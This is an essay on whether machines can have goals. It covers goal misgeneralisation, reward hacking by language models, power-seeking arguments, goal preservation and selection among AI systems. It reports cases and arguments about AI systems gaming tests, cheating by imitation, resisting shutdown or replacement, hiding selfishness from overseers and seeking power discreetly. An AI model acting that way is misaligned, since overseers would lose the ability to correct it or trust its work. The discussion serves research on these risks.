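Suppose a program starts in a room with a door. Opening the door earns no reward and leads to a second room, which contains a prize worth 1. Taking the prize ends the game. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let every estimate start at 0.

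On the first try, opening the door brings no reward and the second room's estimated value is still 0, so the estimate for opening the door stays at 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0. Taking the prize then raises the estimate for that action to 0 + 0.5 × [1 − 0] = 0.5. On the second try, the second room's estimated value is 0.5, so the estimate for opening the door rises to 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225.

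| Try | Value of opening the door | Value of taking the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |

With enough tries, the value of taking the prize approaches 1 and the value of opening the door approaches 0.9. If the first room also contained a token worth 0.3 that ended the game, the program would learn to open the door instead of taking the token.

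Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, calls actions like opening the door instrumental, and bases a definition of agency on them. The program opens the door because doing so has led to reward later on, although no programmer told it that doors matter. Haas draws the same contrast between reward and value using the example of making coffee. Grinding the beans isn't rewarding in itself, but it has value for someone who is going to drink the coffee.

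A program can act instrumentally in this sense and still act more out of habit than the rats that pressed a lever less once its food had become disgusting. Suppose that after long training the prize becomes worthless, and the program first encounters this in a game that starts in the second room. Its estimate for taking the prize falls, but its estimate for opening the door stays at 0.9 until it has opened the door again, because that number includes no information about what is behind the door. Other algorithms, such as R-Max, which Butlin also describes, do store this information. R-Max keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the reward in each situation, and looks several steps ahead before choosing. It would stop opening the door as soon as the second table changed.

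### When the learned goal differs from the reward

The reward is a signal to the training algorithm, and developers often switch that algorithm off when training ends. The program then receives no reward and acts on dispositions that earned reward during training. Usually more than one goal would have earned the same reward, so the training score can't show which one the program has picked up.

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded them only for reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They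 had learned to move right, which had worked just as well in training as seeking the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that a trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels. A program that cycled through three rightward moves, with no information about coins, got it in 55.5%. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) examined the agent's internal state and found signs that it did not represent the coin at all, which suggests that the agent was not seeing the coin and preferring the wall.

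This fault is easy to repair. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere. It is harder to know in advance which two things training has failed to separate. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Their training had never separated colour from shape, so it is hard to call either choice a mistake.

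Langosco and colleagues' most interesting experiment for the question of volition rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the spare keys were useless and fetching them delayed the reward. Collecting keys had begun as a means to reward and become something like a goal in itself. The researchers compare this with evolution, which favoured creatures that left more descendants but produced humans who care more about food and love than about leaving descendants.

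In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for a set of preferences, which is much more than one misplaced goal. They trained 108 agents to fetch objects, such as a red cross or a blue ring, in mazes. Some agents trained on one object, and others on one and then another. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had encountered before, and recorded which object it reached first.

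The agents' choices were mostly consistent, though nothing in training determined them. Brown and Young used each agent's choices between some pairs of objects to give every object a score, and those scores correctly predicted the agent's usual choice in about 90% of the other pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also lasted through the second, even for features that the second task did not reward. This consistency is weak evidence of desire, since an agent that learned to fetch red crosses may go for green ones only because they look similar. It is better evidence that training can leave a machine with a ranking of outcomes that nobody chose.

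Language models can also learn something other than what their trainers meant to reward. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained several models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. On test questions with the answers shuffled, one small model chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, about what guessing would get. The same model got about 67% right when it was trained on shuffled answers instead.

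The models could still do at least some of the maths. A slightly larger model often wrote reasoning that supported the correct answer, then chose a wrong one, usually A. This happened on about 66% of the test questions when another language model judged the reasoning, and on 19% by a simpler check of the final number. Larger models from the same family mostly avoided the shortcut, but a model of similar size from another family fell from 82% correct to 31%, so size alone offers little protection.

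The small model carried its preference for A into other subjects. Given a choice between something harmful and honest work, it picked the harmful option 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B, so it had evidently not learned to prefer harm. It is doubtful that it had acquired a goal either, because choosing A achieves nothing further and the model overcomes no obstacles to do it. The CoinRun agent, which jumps over monsters to get to the right-hand wall, more plausibly has a goal.

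### Paying a machine to be curious

The CoinRun agent learned a goal that nobody intended, but people had still decided what to reward it for. Rewarding a machine for curiosity gives it more control over what it does, because the reward is for learning rather than for any particular result.

The simplest version, which Pathak's team used, rewards the agent for its prediction error. Once a room becomes predictable, the agent stops earning a reward there and moves on. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues tried this in 54 video games and other simulated environments with no other reward, and the agents made progress in many of them.

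A well-known weakness of the method is that agents keep getting rewarded for watching random static on a television, because it is never predictable. When Burda's team put a screen with unpredictable pictures in a maze, their agents learned the maze much more slowly.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already suggested a remedy in 1991, which was to reward learning progress, meaning the *fall* in prediction error. Suppose an agent's error is always 10 when it watches static and always 0 in a familiar corridor, while practice on a new puzzle lowers its error from 10 to 6. A reward equal to its error would give it 10 every time it watched the static, whereas a reward equal to its progress would give it 4 for the puzzle and nothing for the static or the corridor. Progress is harder to measure than error, because the agent has to compare its predictions before and after learning.

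A curious agent does show initiative. It leaves a familiar room without being prompted, and it chooses where to go next based on what it has already learned rather than at random. But an engineer chose the formula that makes it curious. Although the agent has some freedom over what to investigate, it cannot decide that it has learned enough and adopt a different goal.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, argue that play and creative pursuits are hard to explain as the pursuit of external rewards. A curiosity reward partly answers this point, because the program computes it from its own predictions. But it misses much of human curiosity. People find some subjects fascinating and others dull, whereas a program rewarded for learning progress earns as much from studying railway timetables as from studying gossip, if both are equally learnable.

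### Survival and resources as means to other ends

A machine that can plan may also acquire goals by working out what its existing goals require. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers took steps to prevent it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argued for a similar list of goals, which he called convergent because many different final goals lead to them.

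The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if it is switched off. The robot avoids being switched off so that it can deliver the coffee. It need not value its existence or have anything at stake in Jonas's sense. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that this gives the robot a reason to survive only until the coffee arrives, whereas a goal with a broader scope would give it reasons that last much longer.

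J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow do many things, but Gallow isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. To predict what a machine would pursue, we also need to know the drawbacks and the alternatives.

Gallow therefore imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are set by assigning a random value to every way the world might turn out. No outcome is favoured in advance. In a single choice between two options, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, because every set of desires that favours the first has an equally likely counterpart that favours the second. If the options are to seize a power station or to leave it alone, rationality by itself does not make Sia more likely to prefer either.

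In a series of choices, however, random desires favour options that lead to more choices. Suppose that Sia is offered one prize a day for five days. Taking a prize ends the game, and Sia must take the fifth if it gets that far. It will take the first prize only if that is its favourite of the five, so the chance that it waits is 80%. Gallow also finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance, but it can be slight. In one illustration with three options, Sia's chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

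But keeping options open can mean risking survival. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Because roulette can lead to more choices, a Sia with random desires is more likely to choose it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends more of the original idea. Tarsney measures power by the range of results an agent can bring about, including gambles as well as certainties. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random desires is more likely to choose it. If it offers more in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even take some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, since an agent that stays switched on can usually do nothing and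 get whatever would have happened without it.

Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions partly because their agents can care about different things. Gallow's agent, Sia, can care about how a result comes about, so it may prefer being destroyed to surviving and doing nothing. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, so it treats those two options as much the same. Gallow's assumption is more general, but training seems unlikely to produce many machines that prefer to be destroyed.

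Tarsney also proves that no single measure of power can predict every choice, because which of two positions is more powerful can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the other three at one in six each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome will prefer the first position, where it is certain to succeed, to the second, where its chance is five in six. An agent that wants only to bring about one outcome will prefer the second, where its chance of success is a half rather than a third.

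The problem disappears for an agent that could bring about almost anything, since that power would help achieve nearly every goal. Tarsney's results are therefore more informative about a machine far stronger than everyone else than about one with many rivals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, remains unconvinced that machines are likely to disempower humanity. Agents usually have several goals, some of which conflict. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An argument that machines are likely to disempower humanity therefore has to show both that power would be useful to them and that they would care so little about everything else that they would accept the consequences.

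Thorstad expects badly misplaced goals to become less likely as systems learn from broader data. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. This is mildly reassuring, but a model that gives a good answer may not act on it. The models in Mishra and colleagues' study often worked out the right option and then chose another.

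Real machines do not get their goals at random, and Gallow sets aside the possibility that training a machine for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. How far a machine seeks resources will depend largely on how ambitious its task is and on what else it has learned to care about. A machine trained to bring someone milk as quickly as possible has no use for a power station, but one trained to keep a business growing for ten years would need money, computers and some assurance that nobody would switch it off. Punishing a machine for seeking power may not stop it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that gaining power often helps with tasks that developers reward, so training against it could teach a system to seek power discreetly.

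### Whether a machine would keep its final goals

Omohundro and Bostrom both thought a machine would try to keep its final goal, for much the same reason that Häggström's machine would usually refuse to swap paperclips for ecosystems. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and then pick whichever of two prizes it prefers, or adopt new desires that will make it pick the first prize. It can then keep its desires and get the first prize, keep them and get the second, or change them and get the first. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, Sia will keep its desires two times out of three, so it tends to keep them but is far from certain to.

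*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require even this much. An agent is irrational in the relevant sense if it fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has. An agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it, so it can't be failing in this way. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it is little help in predicting what a particular machine will do. A paperclip maximiser would still rank a change of goal near the bottom of its options.

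Wolfhart Totschnig poses a more radical challenge in *Fully autonomous AI*. Totschnig finds operational autonomy an oddly weak notion, because philosophers since Kant have usually taken autonomy to mean deciding for oneself what to pursue. Totschnig argues that a machine could be autonomous in this fuller sense. If it developed a general understanding of the world and of itself, as people do, it might well change its final goal in the process. This is a claim about what is possible in principle, not about what engineers can build now.

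A change in a machine's beliefs can make its goal ambiguous, although the usual view seems to assume that the goal can stay the same. Suppose a machine's final goal is to keep ghosts out of a house, and it then learns that there are no ghosts. It could conclude that its work is done, or it could decide that what mattered was whether the residents felt safe, and start fitting better locks. The original goal doesn't settle which is correct, because whoever wrote it assumed that ghosts exist. Peter de Blanc described this kind of problem in 2011 and called it an ontological crisis. A machine that learns a great deal could go through several of these crises and end up with a goal that its makers would not recognise, without ever deciding to abandon the old one.

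Deliberate revision is harder to explain. According to Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Totschnig expects a machine's values to guide the change. A defender of the usual view can then say that those values were the machine's final goal all along. This is the circularity that Häggström admitted, and it protects the usual view from objections but makes it less useful. A machine could give up paperclips for ecosystems after long reflection and still count as having kept its final goal, though anyone relying on it for paperclips would disagree.

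Totschnig asks how confident we could be that a machine choosing its own principles would include respect for human beings. A machine's ability to revise its goals doesn't give us that confidence, because it might abandon good goals as well as harmful ones.

In experiments so far, goals have usually changed less dramatically. Further training strengthened some preferences in Brown and Young's agents and weakened others, and the order of the tasks affected the result. The agents did not defend their preferences or reflect on them. To protect a goal or revise it on purpose, a machine would have to represent the goal, foresee a change to it and be able to affect whether the change happened. The CoinRun agent, which probably did not represent the coin, could do none of this. A language model can at least describe a goal and discuss how training might alter it.

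## Whether selection among machines could repeat what evolution did

In reinforcement learning, a person decides what the machine gets rewarded for. Nobody did this for the first animals, whose appetites and aversions came from natural selection, as some creatures left more descendants than others. If something similar happened to AI systems, their final goals could come from a history of copying that no engineer had planned.

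### What selection needs

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. None of these conditions requires genes or even life, so they can also hold for languages, car designs or computer programs.

George Price published an equation in the same year for how selection changes a trait. If copies exactly resemble their originals, the average value of a trait z changes in one generation by:

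Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄

Here w is the number of copies each individual leaves, and w̄ is its average. The covariance, Cov(w,z), is the average of wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative when they leave fewer.

Suppose a company runs many variants of an AI system, and half of them resist replacement, for example by persuading users to put off upgrades. Let z be 1 for resisters and 0 for the others, and let w be the number of copies a variant leaves. If each resister leaves 1.2 copies and each of the others leaves 0.8, w averages 1, z averages 0.5, and w times z averages half of 1.2, or 0.6. The covariance is then 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the share of resisters rises from 50% to 60%. If users prefer docile systems by the same margin, the covariance is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the share falls to 40%.

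After ten generations at the same relative rates of copying, resisters would make up about 98% of the population in the first case and about 2% in the second.

Price's full equation has another term for systematic differences between copies and their originals. Suppose the company retrains every new copy, and one in six of the resisters' copies becomes docile. The resisters' share then falls from 60% back to 50%, which cancels the effect of selection.

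The equation works the same way whether users choose the copies or the programs copy themselves. But it can't predict whether the covariance will be positive or negative, and most of the dispute over real AI systems is about that.

### Programs that copy themselves

Selection could not begin on Earth until something could make copies of itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) tested whether self-copying programs would appear without anyone designing them. The researchers filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes, in a language where only 10 of the 256 possible bytes were instructions. In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and split it back into two. A running program could overwrite itself and its partner. The researchers did not give the programs a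 task or score them.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Another 1,000 runs were stopped after 128 rounds, and only three had takeovers, which suggests that self-copying programs rarely came from a lucky start. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched off random mutation. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

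In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a later team that included Agüera y Arcas, found a simpler explanation. The first study could detect replicators only once they had taken over, but the later team's test could identify a single one. On average, the soup went through about 5 million programs before producing its first replicator. Generating programs from random bytes took 29 million attempts, but this fell to 450,000 when about half the bytes were instructions, and to 94,000 after a small further adjustment. The interactions let a replicator spread once it existed, but they were not an especially good way of finding one.

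Replicators do not appear in every programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. None appeared in billions of executions, but when they added one by hand, it often took over.

Copying alone does not give a program anything like a goal. A simple replicator in the soup runs the same few instructions no matter what is next to it. More interesting behaviour can evolve once replicators compete. The biologist Thomas Ray started his Tierra system, built around 1990, with an 80-instruction replicator he had written himself. Its descendants mutated and competed for processor time and memory, and *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that both parasitism and symbiosis evolved. One parasite, only 45 instructions long, had lost the code for copying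 itself and used its neighbours' code instead. Tierra had no separate reward for parasitism, which spread because parasites left more copies.

Avida, a later system, also starts with a handwritten replicator, but gives programs extra processor time for doing calculations. Richard Lenski and colleagues used it in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003) to study how a complicated ability could evolve. They rewarded nine logical operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, which compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where they match, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only that operation in another 50 populations, it never evolved.

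Selection thus built the complex ability from simpler ones that were already useful. In the same way, nervous systems that let animals plan seem to have developed from ones that only coordinated movement. If the capacity to form new final goals has no useful intermediate stages in an AI system, selection might never produce it.

### Creatures that inherit their values

Unlike animals, Avida's programs do not learn during their lives. Evolution influences what animals learn by determining what they find pleasant or painful. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes evolution as changing animals' internal rewards over generations, and learning as changing their behaviour within a lifetime.

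Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, reproduced this arrangement in simulated creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. A creature that stored enough energy either cloned itself or mated with a neighbour. Each inherited two small neural networks. One rated how good the creature's situation was, and stayed fixed for life. The other chose its actions and learned from those ratings, so if the rating rose after a move, the creature became more likely to repeat it. According to *Chapter 3*, a set of lecture notes on genetic algorithms in science, the genetic code consisted of 84 four-bit numbers, which allows 2<sup>336</sup> different creatures.

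The creatures in Ackley and Littman's simulation inherited their likes and dislikes; no programmer told them that food was good. A creature that inherited a liking for predators would learn to approach them, and would probably die before passing the liking on. Populations that could both learn and evolve lasted longest before dying out, followed by those that could only learn. Those that could only evolve did little better than those that could do neither. One likely reason is that "plants are good" takes few genes to encode, whereas instructions for reaching a plant take many.

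Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that a "motivation system" must evolve together with the behaviour it evaluates. Pain, for example, is useful only to an animal that can learn to avoid its causes.

Ackley and Littman's experiment leaves open which values selection ought to favour. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, answered this for a very simple world by trying 3,240 possible sets of rewards. Their agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Every step on which it was not hungry added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The agent learned by Q-learning over 75,000 steps, and never received its fitness score as such, only the rewards under test. These were the rewards that led to the highest fitness:

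| Agent's condition | Fitness gained per step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

The best rewards penalised a hungry agent for being thirsty, even though water contributed nothing directly to fitness. Every set of rewards that beat the best set based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because agents rewarded too much for not being thirsty drank often but ate too little.

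Water contributes to fitness only by helping the agent eat, but the agent finds relief from thirst rewarding in itself. Selection can therefore turn what is useful for survival into something a creature pursues for its own sake. The agents that collected spare keys developed a similar preference, but theirs was not useful. Singh and colleagues suggest that animals came to enjoy play and exploration in much the same way.

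Their computer tried every set of rewards on a list, however, so the experiment shows which rewards selection would favour, not that evolution would find them. The researchers also decided what counted as fitness, whereas Ackley and Littman wrote only the rules of a world in which creatures could starve or reproduce. Ackley and Littman did not choose their creatures' values and could not have predicted them in detail, so it is harder to say that those values belonged to the programmers.

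### Whether competition favours selfish AI

Companies copy the AI systems that succeed. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this is enough to meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, even without a simulated world where systems compete for food. Systems vary because companies, armies and individuals want different things from AI. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse designs and data, and because systems can imitate one another. Some systems also spread more widely than others.

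Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish systems. He gives the example of one company that tells its agent not to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will be under pressure to copy it. Even if they dislike what it does, they may lose business to competitors if they refuse. For similar reasons, systems that only appear useful may spread, and so may systems that people find hard to switch off. Hendrycks adds that evolution could be very fast, because several generations of AI might fit into a few minutes.

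By "selfish", Hendrycks means that a system acts in ways that spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. He says a system that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed is often selfish. By that standard, a cash machine could be selfish towards bank clerks, so even if competition favours selfish systems, they won't necessarily want anything. But Ackley and Littman's creatures show how selection might lead to something closer to wanting. If an AI system keeps learning while people use it, selection for systems that keep their users could also favour internal rewards for doing so.

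Hendrycks's argument is about what spreads, whereas Omohundro's and Bostrom's are about what a rational machine would choose. Hendrycks thinks a paperclip maximiser would do badly against rivals that did not waste effort on paperclips. A selfish system might even sacrifice itself to help similar systems, as a worker bee dies defending a hive of its relatives.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have kept aggressive dogs from reproducing, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. An animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction, and people also control which AI systems they develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts from a definition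 of natural selection that includes breeding, but then predicts the results of blind selection.

They argue that whether domesticated AI is safe depends on what its breeders want. People have bred some dogs to fight, and armies may want aggressive machines.

Hendrycks anticipated this reply, arguing that competition largely determines what people select. A manager who picks the most profitable agent because rivals will do the same has little choice. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also reward safety. Airlines and nuclear power companies compete, yet both industries have become safer through regulation and engineering, and passengers have also pushed airlines to improve by avoiding dangerous ones. They admit that AI will be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works. But they don't think shaping its behaviour requires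 a full understanding, since breeders produced docile animals long before anyone knew about DNA.

The analogy with breeding works best for traits that people can see. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that man can act "only on external and visible characters". People soon notice if a dog bites or a plane crashes. An AI system, however, might resist replacement in a way that users like, for example by learning so much about them that switching to another system feels like losing a friend. Users would not have chosen resistance to replacement, but the covariance between that trait and fitness in Price's equation would still be positive.

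Boudry and Friederich consider a machine that hides its selfishness from the people selecting it. They reply that such a machine must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is fair but incomplete, because a machine might also protect itself to finish a task, like Russell's robot fetching coffee. Selection could then favour machines that did this without attracting attention, even if none of them started out valuing its own survival.

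### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Hendrycks's claim that AI systems can inherit behaviour by imitation now has some experimental support. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code designed to produce the wrong answer.

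Most of the experiments used the same OpenAI model. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent in each network that always cheated. The share of cheats rose to 30% after three more rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

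Lewontin's conditions roughly fit the cheat itself. Agents submitted different solutions, other agents imitated what they saw, and cheating spread more readily than honest work. But the agents did not evolve, since the models' weights stayed the same throughout. The evidence that they passed cheating on to later agents or tasks is also much weaker:

- When the same agent went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again. So did 32% of those that had seen an empty record.
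- When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%.
- In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that moved on to a second problem followed the rules.

Cheating also depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid leaves open whether cheating would last if it got into a shared memory or into the data used to train later models, which would be much closer to biological inheritance.

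The results give some support to both sides of the dispute about domestication. The designers wrote the rule against cheating, but their automatic check accepted cheats, so the system favoured behaviour they had forbidden. Hendrycks worries about this sort of gap between what people want and what they select. Better supervision helped, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. A line stating that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Yet even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat.

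### Machines that reproduce without supervision

Domesticated animals can escape and go feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that it would be dangerous if AI systems did the same, copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time. They expect that after many generations such systems would seek dominance and resist being switched off. They add that very intelligent machines might plan their own descendants, as human breeders plan litters. Blind selection would then matter most among machines that were good at copying themselves but bad at planning.

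In *Modelling the Threat from AI* (*Organisms*), Ali Hossaini (2025) thinks the nearer danger is "biodigital agents" that gather their own energy and reproduce, because agency evolved long before intelligence. Zebra mussels do a lot of damage to lakes and rivers without being intelligent, and machines that could build their own replacements might spread in a similar way.

To prevent this, Hossaini proposes engineering standards to stop machines from taking energy directly from their surroundings, audits of energy use to detect any that have begun to act for themselves, and plans for containing outbreaks.

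The digital replicators in the soup and in Tierra confirm that spreading doesn't require intelligence, but they ran in environments that researchers had built. The machines in Hossaini's examples, such as a simple robot that learned to avoid obstacles, did not build their own replacements. Computer viruses do copy themselves, but as far as Hossaini knows, they do not mutate spontaneously. A random change to ordinary software is more likely to break it than to improve it, whereas Ray designed Tierra's language so that mutated programs would often still run.

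The proposed rules might also miss the most likely kind of feral machine. A program that spread between data centres would not need to gather energy, because people already supply the computers with electricity. An audit would have to detect the program's small share of the data centres' very large electricity use.

### What evolution's success means for engineers

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both argued that if evolution, a process without foresight, could produce human intelligence, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012).

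One way to use evolution's method would be to run it again on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated what this would cost if the simulation included only nervous systems. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. About 10<sup>25</sup> neurons exist at any one time, many of them in insects.
2. A simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 calculations for each second of the neuron's life.
3. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life.

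Multiplying these figures gives 10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>37</sup> calculations per second for a whole year. Shulman and Bostrom's estimates range from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron is. A supercomputer that does 10<sup>18</sup> calculations per second would have to be 10<sup>19</sup> times faster to reach 10<sup>37</sup>, and it would need still more computing power to simulate the world in which the animals lived.

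Engineers could do much better than this because evolution did not select specifically for intelligence. Animals also had to fight infections, find mates and wait years for their offspring to mature. A simulation could leave much of this out and select directly for intelligence. But nobody knows how much work this would save, so the calculation doesn't give a useful lower limit.

The other difficulty is that our own existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Intelligence might evolve on one in ten Earth-like planets, or on only one in a billion. If the universe has enough planets, intelligent beings will exist either way. All of them will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, so they can't infer from this which figure is right.

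This reasoning depends on how we should treat the fact that we exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who actually exist. Observers see intelligence on their own planet in both cases, so that observation doesn't favour either figure. Under the rival self-indication assumption, your existence favours theories that predict more observers. The one-in-ten theory predicts a hundred million times as many as the one-in-a-billion theory, so our existence would strongly suggest that intelligence evolves easily. Philosophers disagree about which assumption is right, and both have some strange consequences.

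Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that depends less on our having evolved. Octopuses and crows evolved their skill at solving problems separately from humans. We would be here even if they had never developed it, so their success suggests that at least some of the steps towards intelligence are not extremely unlikely. It is weaker evidence about earlier steps that these animals share with us, such as the origin of life or of nerve cells. The timing of major changes in Earth's history is also evidence, but it is harder to interpret. They concluded that a more cautious, probabilistic version of the argument still largely holds.

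They were asking about human-level intelligence, which is much harder to evolve than simple likes and dislikes. Ackley and Littman's creatures needed only 84 numbers to inherit standards of good and bad and a starting point for learning how to act on them. Today's language models have gained many intellectual abilities by learning from human writing, without repeating a billion years of evolution. Selection acting on such models could change what they try to achieve without first having to create intelligence, because they can already plan.

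## Which machines count as agents, and by which tests

A language model that can plan is not necessarily an agent, and an agent does not necessarily want anything. Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature simply assumes that artificial systems can act. Philosophers who do argue about it use tests of very different difficulty. Some would let in a chess program, while Harry Frankfurt's might exclude a few humans. (Tests that require a living body exclude every machine now in use. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, note that language models lack biological bodies and any bodily way of sensing and moving.)

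Four cases help show where the tests differ: a thermostat, a program that learned to play video games by reinforcement learning, a language-model agent from 2026, and an adult human.

### Predicting a machine from its goals

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. You can work from its physics, from what its designer built it to do, or from the assumption that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. He called the last the intentional stance. A chess computer's opponent takes this stance by assuming that it wants to win and preparing for a strong move, rather than calculating voltages to predict what it will play.

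Dennett counts something as an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, a phrase quoted in List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). On this view, there is no deeper fact about whether the system really has goals. The word "usefully" rules out a lectern. You could say that it stays where it is because it wants to, but you already knew it would stay there. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* excludes pocket calculators for a similar reason, since a calculator has no state that it keeps seeking or restoring.

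A thermostat keeps returning a room to a set temperature. We can say that it wants the room at 20 degrees, believes the room is at 18, and therefore turns on the heating. This description predicts its behaviour correctly, but "the heating comes on below 20" is just as accurate and much shorter. Dennett was willing to treat the thermostat as a very simple case of a system with beliefs and desires, though describing it that way adds little.

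One worry is that agency then depends on who is looking. Dennett replied that the pattern in an agent's behavior is real even if some observers miss it. He imagined Martians who can predict the motion of every particle on Earth but have no idea that people have beliefs. They would foresee a stockbroker's every movement when she orders some shares, but they would not see that she could have placed the same order by telephone or by letter, with different movements and the same effect on the market.

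When beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour well, List prefers to treat this as evidence that the system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it doesn't give them the ability. List's approach seems safer for language-model agents, because they learned from text written by people with beliefs and desires and would tend to sound like agents even if something else explained their behaviour.

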